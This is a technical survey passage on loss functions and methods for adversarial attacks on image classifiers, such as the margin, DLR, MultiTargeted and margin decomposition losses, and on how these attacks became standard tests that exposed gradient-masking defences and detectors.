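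Multiplying the logits changes the direction of the gradient, which explains the stronger attack better than the reason Hitaj and colleagues give. Suppose the top wrong class leads each of the eight others by 0.2 logits. Cross-entropy then gives it only 13% of the weight among the wrong classes. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the lead to 2 and the weight to 48%, so the attack concentrates more on the class closest to winning. Hitaj and colleagues write that multiplying the logits restores the gradient, and they cite the test by Croce and Hein. But Croce and Hein divided the logits, and multiplying them makes the gradient more likely to round to zero.

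If this is right, the margin loss should help without any rescaling, and it does. On a version of the model trained with extra data, Antoniou and colleagues measured 66.67% accuracy with cross-entropy and 60.40% with the margin loss, the largest gap among their 25 models. The reweighting may cause the problem because training then does little to increase logit differences on images with small weights.

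The same explanation does not fit every network with small logits. Schwinn and colleagues found that a model by Jin and Rinard never gave any class a probability above 51%. Auto-PGD left this model with 52.3% accuracy using cross-entropy, 47.8% using the margin loss and 21.3% using DLR. Rescaling the logits lowered the cross-entropy figure to 18.3%, below those of both losses that researchers had designed to replace it. Concentrating on one rival class cannot explain this result, because the margin loss already does that.

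Sometimes an attack fails for reasons that have little to do with its loss. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained a network to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial copy, and reported that this raised ImageNet accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that two related methods made the loss surface hard for PGD to climb without making the network robust. They also found that the networks by Kannan and colleagues were not drastically better than ones with adversarial training alone. To overcome the problem, they searched thoroughly over PGD's settings and used many random restarts.

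An attacker can sometimes detect a failing loss without running a second attack for comparison. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 on the 0–1 scale, the ball contains every possible image, so a working attack should reduce accuracy to zero. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) describes such a test with Auto-PGD and cross-entropy. One model's accuracy stayed above zero even after extensive tuning, so the researchers changed the loss. They call the replacement a modified DLR loss, but their formula has no denominator, which makes it the plain margin loss.

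## Where the margin loss fails and the losses built to repair it

The margin loss has no exponentials that can round to zero, but its value still grows with the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein's DLR loss removes this dependence.

### Dividing by another logit difference

Let $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ be the classes in order of decreasing logit. Croce and Hein define

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

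The cat image with logits 2, 1 and 0 has a margin of −1 and a DLR of (1 − 2)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 10 changes the margin to −10 but leaves the DLR at (10 − 20)/(20 − 0) = −0.5. Like the margin loss, DLR is positive only when the model misclassifies the image. It requires at least three classes because the denominator contains the third-largest logit.

The targeted version has a different denominator:

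$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}.$$

This needs four classes. Suppose the cat image has a fourth class, "fish", with a logit of −1, and the attacker's target is "bird", the third-largest. With the untargeted denominator, the loss would be (0 − 2)/(2 − 0) = −1. It would stay at −1 as long as "cat" ranked first and "bird" third, so its gradient would be zero. The new denominator is 2.5, so the loss is −0.8 and has a usable gradient.

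Removing the scale does not by itself make PGD stronger. Sign steps already discard any constant factor in the gradient, so multiplying a network's logits by 10 has no effect on PGD with the margin loss. Croce and Hein say only that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask the gradient. In an attack with sign steps, the denominator matters mainly because it also depends on the image and so changes the gradient's direction. For a correctly classified image, the gradient of DLR is proportional to

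$$\nabla_x z_{\pi_2} - r\,\nabla_x z_{\pi_3} - (1-r)\,\nabla_x z_y, \qquad r = \frac{z_y - z_{\pi_2}}{z_y - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

The margin loss raises the top rival's logit and lowers the true one. DLR also raises the top rival's logit, but it splits the lowering between the true class and the third class. For the cat image, $r$ is 0.5, so the two get equal weight. In copy B, with logits of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, the two rivals are tied and $r$ is 1. The gradient with respect to the cat's logit is then zero, and the loss is −1, its lowest possible value, although the image is almost misclassified.

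This helps on some networks and hurts on others. In Croce and Hein's comparison, DLR's largest lead over the margin loss was on the second network by Wang and Zhang, where the margin loss left 56.71% accuracy and DLR left 35.15%, a gap of more than 21 points. Both results come from plain PGD with a fixed step, so the scale of the logits cannot explain the difference. On the network by Atzmon and colleagues, the margin loss was stronger by about 4.4 points.

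Xu and colleagues showed that rescaling the logits of a TRADES model changes the strength of PGD with cross-entropy, and they removed the scale in another way. A network usually computes each logit from a vector of features and a vector of weights for the class. Their attack replaces the logit with the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, multiplied by a constant, and then uses cross-entropy. The result doesn't depend on the length of either vector, but the network's label does depend on the lengths of the weight vectors and on a constant that the network adds for each class. The class with the largest cosine may therefore not be the predicted one, so this loss, unlike the margin loss, doesn't correspond exactly to the label.

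### Trying every rival

In the second version of the earlier two-pixel example, the attack using the margin loss moved toward the highest-scoring wrong class and ended at a corner where the label was still correct, although the other wrong class could have overtaken the correct one.

The MultiTargeted attack by Gowal and colleagues avoids this by maximising $z_t - z_y$ for one fixed wrong class $t$ throughout each run. It then restarts with the next class, and succeeds if any run does. The attack is still untargeted because any wrong label counts as success. In the two-pixel example, the run for the second rival lowers the first pixel and raises the second, moving directly to the adversarial corner.

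The MultiTargeted paper gives a one-dimensional example in which only one of the two wrong classes can score higher than the correct class. An attack with the margin loss succeeds from a random start half the time, so two restarts succeed with probability $1 - 0.5^2$, or 75%. MultiTargeted uses one restart for each wrong class and always succeeds. In a more extreme version, the class that can beat the correct one scores higher than the other wrong class only near the edge of the ball, and two restarts with the margin loss succeed 25% of the time.

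Gowal and colleagues prove that this holds for any linear classifier. If the allowed set is convex and the attacker makes at least one run for each wrong class, MultiTargeted finds the largest possible margin. The proof depends on the order of two maximisations:

$$\max_\delta \max_{t \ne y}\,(z_t - z_y) = \max_{t \ne y} \max_\delta\,(z_t - z_y).$$

On the left, the attacker maximizes a function that can have several local maxima, while each inner problem on the right has a single linear function, whose gradient points the same way everywhere, so the starting point does not matter. The result also covers a network that is exactly linear inside the ball, but not one that is only approximately linear.

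They also generated a million random linear classifiers with one input value and three classes. Where an adversarial example existed, two restarts with the margin loss found one 96.16% of the time. The success rate was 100% when a perturbation could produce either wrong class, but only 92.39% when it could produce just one. Perturbations can produce few wrong classes on a robust network, so this failure should be most common on the strongest defences.

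The gain on real networks is smaller. The table shows robust accuracy when both attacks made the same number of gradient computations, 180,000 per image on CIFAR-10. The last column adds runs with the ordinary margin loss, which takes about 11% more computation.

| Network | Tuned PGD | MultiTargeted | MultiTargeted plus margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
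| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.07% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.36% |

The 44.03% that put Gowal and colleagues at the top of the public contest for the CIFAR-10 network comes from the combined attack, but MultiTargeted alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement over tuned PGD. On the MNIST network, ordinary PGD did better than MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues found that this network is far from linear around its test images, so an attacker benefits more from extra random starts than from a new target. MultiTargeted was stronger on a smaller and more nearly linear MNIST network.

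Targeting can also change the ranking of two defences. Gowal and colleagues compared two ImageNet networks, one with extra "denoising" blocks meant to remove the effects of an attack. The denoising network appeared more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted.

Croce and Hein measured the effect of targeting on DLR by comparing five untargeted runs with nine targeted ones, each aimed at one of the nine wrong classes with the largest logits on the original image. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack was stronger on 35 of 36 networks, although it used nearly twice as many steps. On the CIFAR-10 networks tested at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, it lowered robust accuracy by a median of about 2.75 points more than the untargeted attack. On a defence by Zhang and Xu, which trains on adversarially interpolated images with softened labels, robust accuracy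 was 49.40% under the untargeted attack and 37.54% under the targeted one. On MNIST, the targeted attack was weaker on six of nine networks.

A later attack uses the same loss as MultiTargeted. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) defines the most adversarial example as the image in the ball with the smallest $z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i$, which is the image with the largest margin loss. The attack searches for this image by maximising $z_t - z_y$ for chosen targets. The paper reports higher success rates than PGD with cross-entropy or the ordinary margin loss.

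An attacker who cannot run a targeted attack for every class has to guess which classes the network can be made to predict, and the size of a class's logit is an imperfect guide. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, divide the true class's lead over a rival class by the largest fall in that lead that the gradient at the original image predicts. In an $L_\infty$ ball, this predicted fall is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The ratio does not depend on the scale of the logits, and a ratio below 1 means that the attack should be able to raise the rival's logit above the true class's if the network is linear.

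In the two-pixel example where the margin attack failed, the first rival trails by 1 and has a gradient of $(1, -1)$, so with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ its ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25. The second rival trails by 1.5 but has a gradient of $(-3, 1)$, so its ratio is 1.5/1.6 = 0.94. Choosing the smallest ratio correctly selects the second rival, even though its logit is smaller. DeepFool chooses its nearest boundary in much the same way.

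Huang and colleagues use the predicted fall as a unit of measurement, rather than using the ratio to choose targets. Their main aim is to predict which networks will lose most of their apparent robustness under a longer attack. Across 42 pretrained image networks, they measured how much further 10 steps of PGD lowered the true class's lead than a single step did. Measured in units of the predicted fall, this extra drop had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the accuracy each network lost between 10 and 200 steps, compared with 0.580 when measured in raw logits. They normally compared the true class with one fixed rival, but choosing the top rival again at each altered image gave a similar correlation of 0.797.

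### When one logit dominates the gradient

The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of two parts, $\nabla_x z_r$ for the highest-scoring wrong class $r$ and $-\nabla_x z_y$ for the true class $y$. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) argue that the larger part can lead the attack in a bad direction.

Suppose that brightening a pixel lowers the true class's logit by 3 per unit and the rival's by 1. The margin, the rival's logit minus the true one, rises by 2 per unit, so the attack brightens the pixel. On a linear network this would be correct, however unequal the two changes. On a real network, the true logit may fall steeply at first and then level off before the rival's overtakes it. If the rival's logit keeps rising as the pixel darkens, the adversarial example may lie in that direction. Keeping the same rival throughout the attack does not help, because this can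 happen with only two classes.

To measure the effect, Ma and colleagues look only at pixel values where the two parts have opposite signs. They add up the size of the margin gradient where the rival's part is larger in magnitude, do the same where the true class's part is larger, and divide the greater total by the smaller. For example, let the rival's part be $(3, -1, 2)$ and the true class's part $(-1, 4, 1)$. The rival's part is larger at the first value, where the margin gradient has size 2, and the true class's part is larger at the second, where it has size 3. The third value is excluded because both parts are positive, so the ratio is $3/2 = 1.5$. A high ratio is only a warning sign, because some networks with high ratios are more robust than others with lower ones.

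Their margin decomposition attack begins with one part alone:

$$L_k = \begin{cases} \max_{i \ne y} z_i \ \text{ or } \ -z_y & \text{for the first 20 steps,} \\ \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y & \text{for the remaining 80 steps.} \end{cases}$$

The choice in the first line alternates between restarts. In both stages the step size starts at $2\varepsilon$ and shrinks towards zero. The targeted version replaces the highest-scoring wrong class with a fixed class $t$.

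Ma and colleagues tested 17 CIFAR-10 defences. On six of them, margin decomposition left robust accuracy more than two points lower than the best of the other untargeted attacks did. The table shows four of the six, with TRADES for comparison.

| Training method | Margin loss | DLR | Margin decomposition | Targeted margin loss | Targeted DLR | Targeted decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
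| Adversarial interpolation (Zhang and Xu) | 73.12% | 52.87% | 45.07% | 66.30% | 37.53% | 37.54% |
| Feature scattering | 69.56% | 51.82% | 42.16% | 43.37% | 37.29% | 36.72% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.68% | 50.54% | 39.91% | 48.40% | 35.94% | 34.87% |
| Bilateral adversarial training (Wang and Zhang) | 61.50% | 46.36% | 39.39% | 57.51% | 38.55% | 37.03% |
| TRADES | 55.07% | 53.66% | 52.74% | 52.61% | 52.53% | 52.51% |

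Decomposition is clearly the strongest untargeted attack. When the attacker targets every class, decomposition's advantage over DLR shrinks to at most about 1.5 points, and it disappears on adversarial interpolation. Decomposition is therefore most useful to someone who can make only a few runs per image.

The large early steps, as well as the decomposition, contribute to the drop from 73.12% to 45.07%. When Croce and Hein attacked the same network using plain PGD with the margin loss, accuracy was 67.00% with steps of $\varepsilon/10$ and 57.87% with steps of $2\varepsilon$. Step size probably also explains part of the gap between the targeted margin loss and targeted DLR, since Ma and colleagues used steps of $\varepsilon/10$ for the margin loss and Auto-PGD for DLR.

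Another of their experiments, which ran 20 steps of PGD with the same step size for every loss, gives cleaner evidence for imbalance. On the four unusual defences in the table, raising the top rival's logit alone was more effective than maximising the full margin. On a network with ordinary adversarial training, it was less effective, as expected from a loss that omits lowering the true logit. For one image on the adversarial interpolation network, moving in the direction that should lower the true logit left the margin flat, while moving in the opposite direction raised it steeply.

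Ma and colleagues attribute much of the imbalance to label smoothing, which replaces a training label such as "100% cat" with one that gives the other classes some probability. The network learns to treat all the wrong classes alike, so their logits respond only weakly to the pixels and the true class dominates the gradient. To check this, they trained the same architecture with and without smoothing.

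| Training | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, smoothed labels | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, smoothed labels | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Under PGD, smoothing seems to add almost six points of robustness to the adversarially trained network. Under margin decomposition it adds nothing.

Label smoothing may also explain why DLR did well on certain networks. If the wrong classes are nearly tied, $r$ in the DLR gradient is close to 1, and the loss puts almost no weight on the true logit. This hurts the attack on copy B but helps when the true logit's gradient points the attack in the wrong direction. The three networks on which DLR beat the margin loss by 14 points or more under Auto-PGD come from Wang and Zhang and from Zhang and Xu, whose methods both smooth the labels. If this explanation is right, DLR's main advantage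 has little to do with scale invariance, the property Croce and Hein designed it to have.

Nearly tied classes should also make it harder to choose the rival, because a small change to the image can change which one scores highest. In Croce and Hein's tests, targeting lowered the robust accuracy measured with DLR by more than six points on six CIFAR-10 networks, all from methods that Ma and colleagues identify as imbalanced. The two faults seem to occur together, so a large gain from targeting does not show which of them weakened the untargeted attack.

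### Changing the loss during a run

Since each loss fails on different images, an attacker can also use several in one run. Antoniou and colleagues divided the run into equal stages, switched from cross-entropy to the margin loss halfway, and started each stage from the image that the last one produced. The gain over the better single loss was about one point on CIFAR-10 and averaged 0.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 on ImageNet, where the two losses had been closest in strength.

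Switching losses partway through an attack works only if the two losses are different enough. Switching from the margin loss to DLR changed the result by at most 0.06 points compared with the margin loss alone. Using cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR in three successive stages was hardly better than using two stages. Antoniou and colleagues suggest that the shorter stages did not give each loss enough steps to level off.

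They illustrate the idea with a linear classifier on which the margin loss gets stuck while cross-entropy succeeds. Their printed numbers cannot be right, because the nearest adversarial example is at an $L_2$ distance of 0.50 and the attacker may move only 0.4. In the two-pixel example, cross-entropy likewise led the attack to the rival that the margin loss had missed.

Margin decomposition also changes its loss during the run, and on most networks it does about as well as the three-stage attack of Antoniou and colleagues. They compared the two attacks using one run of 100 steps and the same step-size schedule for each. Their attack was stronger on 13 of 15 CIFAR-10 networks, but only by about 0.1 points on average. The 15 networks did not include the label-smoothing defences on which margin decomposition had helped most.

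### Losses that shift from many rivals to one

Two newer proposals make a similar change gradually within a single formula. The probability margin loss by Xie and colleagues is the margin loss computed from probabilities instead of logits:

$$L_{\mathrm{pm}} = p_r - p_y,$$

where $r$ is again the top rival. Like the logit margin, it is positive exactly when the label is wrong. Carlini and Wagner's hinge on probabilities used the same difference and often failed, but it had to compete with a distance penalty. PGD has no such penalty, and sign steps make the gradient's size irrelevant unless it rounds to zero.

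Xie and colleagues show that the gradient is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy gradients:

$$\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{pm}} = p_y\,\nabla_x(-\log p_y) + p_r\,\nabla_x \log p_r.$$

This sum would be the gradient of the logit margin if its weights were equal, but with these weights its direction depends on how close the attack is to success. Let $d = p_y - p_r$ be the true class's lead in probability. The top rival's logit then has a coefficient of $p_r(1+d)$, and every other wrong logit $i$ has a coefficient of $d\,p_i$. When the network is very confident, $d$ is close to 1, so the top rival counts about twice as much relative to the others as it does in cross-entropy. At the decision boundary $d$ is 0, and only the logits of the top rival and the true class remain, as in the margin loss.

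For the original cat image, the probability margin loss gives the dog class 90% of the weight on wrong classes, while cross-entropy gives it 73%. In copy B, where the two rivals are tied, cross-entropy splits the weight equally, but the probability margin loss gives 97% to whichever rival it selects as the top one.

Xie and colleagues used this loss in a two-stage attack modelled on margin decomposition. The first 25 of 100 steps raise $p_r$ or lower $p_y$, and the rest maximise $p_r - p_y$. Lowering $p_y$ moves the image in the same direction as raising cross-entropy, so a run that begins this way resembles the alternation by Antoniou and colleagues. Xie and colleagues report that their attack beat other individual attacks on leading RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

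However, the loss brings back a problem with cross-entropy. On a defensively distilled network, the probabilities round to exactly 1 and 0, so all the coefficients are zero. The leading RobustBench models do not seem to have such extreme logits, so tests on them would not reveal this weakness.

The other proposal addresses rounding directly. Yu and colleagues repair cross-entropy instead of replacing it. They build on an earlier loss called MIFPE, which rescales the logits before computing cross-entropy:

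$$L = \mathrm{CE}\Big(\frac{T}{\Delta}\,z,\; y\Big), \qquad \Delta = z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_2}.$$

MIFPE sets $T = 1$, so the two largest logits always differ by 1 after rescaling. The attack treats $\Delta$ as a constant when it computes the gradient, because with two classes the rescaled difference would otherwise never change and the gradient would be zero. Logits of 200, 100 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, which restores the gradient that had rounded to zero.

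The division also changes how much weight each wrong class gets in the gradient. Suppose the attack has brought the logits to 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, with the true class first. Ordinary cross-entropy gives the top wrong class 60% of the weight on wrong classes. MIFPE divides the logits by the gap between the top two, 0.1, giving 10, 9 and 5, and the top wrong class's share rises to 98%. As the attack approaches the boundary, MIFPE usually concentrates on one wrong class, although two tied classes still share the weight equally. Some of MIFPE's success may come from this change in the gradient's direction and not only from smaller rounding errors.

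Yu and colleagues replace $T = 1$ with a value they derive by maximising the part of the gradient that closes the gap between the top two logits, relative to the worst rounding error. Until the attack succeeds, this means maximising $T(1 - p_y)$, where $p_y$ comes from the rescaled logits. With two classes, the best $T$ is about 1.28, which makes the relevant part of the gradient about 4% larger than $T = 1$ does. With ten classes and all nine rivals tied, the best $T$ is about 2.10 and the increase is about 43%. Both gains are tiny compared with the many orders of magnitude that dividing by $\Delta$ can recover. Yu and colleagues nevertheless report that their version, T-MIFPE, produced stronger attacks than cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR and MIFPE on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

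## Why the attacks became a standard test for defences

By early 2018, Athalye and colleagues were calling it "standard practice" to test a defence against iterative optimisation attacks, citing the Carlini–Wagner attacks, PGD and the iterated sign method of Kurakin and colleagues as examples. The losses that improve on the margin loss date from 2019 or later.

### What Carlini and Wagner asked of defenders

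Carlini and Wagner proposed their attacks as a benchmark in the paper that broke defensive distillation. They asked designers of new defences to repeat the paper's two tests by attacking the defended network directly and by transferring high-confidence adversarial examples to it from an undefended network.

Carlini and Wagner recommended the $L_2$ attack for the direct test, reasoning that a defence that stops it will also stop the other two. This is true of the $L_0$ attack, which runs the $L_2$ attack in every round, but less obviously so of the $L_\infty$ attack. Most defences also only increase the distance an attacker needs, and a given $L_2$ distance may guarantee only a much smaller $L_\infty$ distance. If the nearest adversarial example to a CIFAR-10 image is 0.5 away in $L_2$, its $L_\infty$ distance could be as small as $0.5/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.009$, less than a third of the usual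 budget of 8/255.

### Code that anyone could run

Carlini and Wagner published the code for all three attacks and for training the networks they had tested. Shared libraries also included the attacks. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes one of the first such libraries, CleverHans. The report's 26 authors include Carlini, as well as Papernot and McDaniel, who had helped to invent defensive distillation.

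The argument for a shared library of attacks is that a good test result is ambiguous. The network may be robust, or the attack's implementation may be weak, as *A Counter-Forensic Method for CNN-Based Camera Model Identification* (2018) points out, citing CleverHans. *Foolbox* (2017) introduced a second library, which worked with more software frameworks and aimed to make the robustness of different models comparable.

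*Machine Learning in Python* (2020) compares five such libraries in a table. All five include a Carlini–Wagner attack, the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool, but only two include the older L-BFGS attack. *Advbox* (2020), which describes one of the five libraries, notes that researchers often use the Carlini–Wagner attack as a baseline for $L_2$.

Goodfellow (2018) wrote in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that by benchmarking with CleverHans "you can be sure that your model is robust to the best known attacks". That is true only if the library's versions of the attacks are as strong as the originals and the attacks suit the defence being tested, and each condition sometimes fails.

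### The ten detectors

Some designers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, using their $L_2$ attack throughout. They considered an attacker who does not know about the detector, one who knows all its parameters, and one who knows how the designer trained it but has to attack a copy.

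To fool a classifier and a detector together, the attacker needs a single loss that covers both. Let $d$ be the detector's output, positive when it judges the image adversarial. Carlini and Wagner added an extra class to the classifier, with the logit

$$z_{\text{extra}} = (d + 1) \cdot \max_j z_j.$$

As long as the largest ordinary logit is positive, the extra class has the largest logit when $d$ is positive, and the classifier's own label does when $d$ is negative. The attacker can then apply the usual hinge loss to all the logits, including the extra one.

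For example, the classifier gives copy A of the cat image logits of 1.4, 1.6 and 0, and labels it "dog". If a detector gives it $d = 0.5$, the extra logit is 2.4, and the hinge for the target "dog" is 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8. The attack therefore continues, even though the classifier already mislabels the image. Once $d$ falls to −0.5, the extra logit is 0.8 and the hinge is zero.

Carlini and Wagner chose this formula because it is mostly linear in the outputs of the two networks, so that one constant $c$ can work throughout the search, as in the original attack.

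The table gives the main result for each detector. The distances are mean $L_2$ distances. The mean for the undefended MNIST network was 2.05.

| What the detector uses | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST distance rises to 2.26 |
| Separate network that examines the image | MNIST distance rises to 2.31 |
| Separate network that reads inner layers | CIFAR-10 distance rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
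| Principal components of the image | Fails if the attack changes only the leading components |
| Classifier restricted to the leading components | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | Catches 62% of MNIST attacks but rejects 37% of clean images |
| Statistical test on a whole set of images | Cannot tell 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images from clean ones |
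| Density of features in the last hidden layer | MNIST distance rises to 3.81; no use on CIFAR-10 |
| Agreement between runs with random neurons off | Distance rises to 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring before classification | No increase in distance |

Several detectors failed even against attackers who did not know about them. One of these, a network that takes the classifier's inner layers as input, caught 99% of examples from the fast gradient sign and saliency-map attacks. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of clean images. Testing only with the older attacks would not have revealed this weakness.

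The detector that switches off random neurons was the hardest to beat. It measures how much the network's probabilities vary between runs, and it still detected 60% of the examples made with the extra-class formula. Carlini and Wagner attributed this failure to the probabilities, which again left no good value of $c$. They dropped the formula and averaged the ordinary logit hinge over several fixed choices of neurons, so that the network would choose the target class whichever neurons were off. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

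Carlini and Wagner conclude that two of the ten detectors they tested helped only on simple datasets. This understates the effect of the detector that randomly drops neurons, since they report that attacks on CIFAR-10 needed about five times as much distortion to evade it. Elsewhere they call it the only detector they did not completely break, although the changes to CIFAR-10 images were still too small to see.

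The study compares strong and weak attacks, not the logit hinge and cross-entropy within the same attack. It supports using a strong optimiser with a well-scaled loss, and says little about whether the margin loss is the best choice. Its recommendations to defenders were more detailed than those of 2016:

- Test with the strongest known attacks, and treat the fast gradient sign and saliency-map attacks as a first check only.
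- Show that an attacker who knows about the defence also fails, by building a loss that covers both the classifier and the detector.
- Report how many attacks a detector catches when it rejects 1% of clean images.
- Use more than MNIST, since several detectors that helped there were useless on CIFAR-10.
- Release the source code, which the designers of seven of the ten detectors had not done.

### The nine conference defences

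By 2018, designers were testing against stronger attacks, and some defences passed. In their study that year, Athalye and colleagues showed that seven of the nine defences they examined had passed by masking their gradients. The next table lists those seven, with the accuracy under attack that the designers had reported, where the study gives it. Most of the final accuracies are for CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 0.031$, but the input transformations and random resizing were tested on ImageNet and Defense-GAN on MNIST.

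| Defence | Reported | After the new attack | What overcame it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding of pixels | 50% | 0% | Smooth stand-in for the encoding |
| Input transformations | over 60% | 0% | Stand-in and averaged gradients |
| Random pruning of neurons | – | 0% | Averaged gradients |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Averaged gradients |
| PixelDefend, which "purifies" the image | 46% | 9% | Stand-in for the purifying step |
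| Detector based on local dimensionality | – | 5% | High-confidence examples |
| Defense-GAN, which regenerates the image | – | 55% | Stand-in for the regenerating step |

The stand-in is a smooth function that replaces a similar step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so a small change to the pixel usually leaves the row the same. The attacker computes the output with the real defence and the gradient with the stand-in. If a step returns almost the same image it received, the stand-in can be a function that returns its input unchanged. Averaging gradients over a defence's random choices helps because a gradient computed for one choice may be wrong for the next. Against random pruning, averaging ten gradients per step was enough, whereas the designers had tested only a single-step attack.

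Athalye and colleagues built these techniques into PGD for $L_\infty$ and into the Carlini–Wagner form of the problem for $L_2$. They used between 100 and 10,000 iterations, and wrote that using an iterative optimiser matters far more than which one is chosen. Attackers could thus start from these familiar attacks and add whatever techniques were needed to break a particular defence.

Without modification, the attacks would often have failed to reveal a defence's weakness. The local-dimensionality detector's designers had adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack to it and reported 0% success. Defense-GAN's designers reported that the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time against their strongest version. Since the $L_2$ attack has no limit on how far it can move an input, both results were signs that the search had failed.

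The local-dimensionality detector then fell to a simpler attack that ignored it altogether. Athalye and colleagues made high-confidence examples on the classifier alone, and the detector accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of clean images. (Their accuracy figures for this case don't quite fit together. The summary gives 5% at $\varepsilon = 0.031$, but the appendix gives 2% at the smaller budget of 0.015.)

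The two defences that did not mask their gradients both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for the network by Mądry and colleagues and could not refute its designers' claims. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but the new attack reduced it to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone. These results favoured Mądry and colleagues' method and their way of measuring robustness.

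### Why PGD with the margin loss took over the results tables

Mądry and colleagues had defined robustness as accuracy inside an $L_\infty$ ball of fixed radius. Athalye and colleagues recommended claims of the same kind, such as 90% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.031$ against an attacker with full access. PGD with the margin loss measures accuracy in this form, so its results can be listed in the same table as those for cross-entropy, with the same budget for every column. The original attacks return distances, which have to be reported in a separate table.

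PGD also needs far less computation. At the rate Rony and colleagues measured, the full $L_2$ attack computes about 360 million gradients for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, while PGD with 20 steps computes 200,000. A designer who already has PGD for training or testing can switch to the margin loss by changing only the line that defines the loss.

That one line makes a useful check possible. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, the two losses usually give results within a few points of each other, so a large gap suggests that one attack is failing. The network that Pang and colleagues trained without adversarial examples showed such a gap. The initial entries in the *cifar10 challenge*, from December 2017, already used both losses, for both PGD and the single-step attack.

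Agreement between the two columns is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because both attacks compute gradients through the same defence and use the same update steps. If part of the defence has no useful derivative, changing the loss does not fix that, and both columns can make the defence look robust when it isn't. Testing with the margin loss helps guard against a bad choice of loss, but not against the problems Athalye and colleagues found in defences that must be attacked using a differentiable stand-in or gradients averaged over random choices.

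### How a routine test goes wrong

The simplest mistake in testing a defence is to stop the attack too early. Athalye and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand iterations, because a defence that only slows attacks down is not more robust. Tests with 20 or 30 steps are useful for comparing similar networks, but a network that is hard to optimise against may remain accurate in such a test only because the attack stopped too soon.

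The original attack also requires choosing a constant, $c$. The best value differs so much between images and networks that a designer who skips the search to save time may get results that reflect a poor choice of $c$.

Another mistake is to compare success rates from attacks with and without a distance limit. The original attack has no limit, so a 100% success rate for it cannot be compared with 55% for PGD at 8/255. Applying the limit afterwards is fair only if the attack minimised the same distance. In the MNIST measurements by Xu, Evans and Qi, the $L_2$ attack's largest change to a pixel averaged more than twice an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3. Most of its examples would probably count as failures at that budget, and the network would look robust to an attack that was minimising a different distance.

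### How the library versions compare

Designers who take an attack from a library inherit the library's assumptions. Kim (2020) asks users of *Torchattacks*, a PyTorch library, to scale images to the range from 0 to 1, move any further normalisation into the model, and check that the model returns one vector with an entry per class. A model that ends in a softmax layer passes that check, but it makes the attack compute its hinge loss on probabilities instead of logits, and the hinge on probabilities failed about half the time in Carlini and Wagner's comparison.

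The libraries also have their own versions of the attacks. For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues ran five versions of the $L_2$ attack on five CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives each version's score. A score of 100% again means that the version matched, on every image, the smallest change that any attack found. The last column is the average of the other five.

| Library | Undefended | Certified | Calibrated adversarial training | Masked gradients | Adversarial training, augmented data | Mean |
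|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0% | 58.2% | 81.3% | 79.0% | 94.4% | 81.8% |
| Foolbox | 95.8% | 58.3% | 77.0% | 67.3% | 94.4% | 78.6% |
| CleverHans | 95.5% | 44.0% | 95.2% | 61.2% | 95.5% | 78.3% |
| ART | 84.8% | 46.6% | 88.6% | 58.0% | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Torchattacks | 65.3% | 60.3% | 44.8% | 69.3% | 84.4% | 64.8% |

All five scored well below the best $L_2$ attacks, DDN and Auto-PGD, which both averaged 92.9%. On the undefended network, the five ranked 16th, 17th, 19th, 28th and 34th of 42 implementations, though no library is best on every network.

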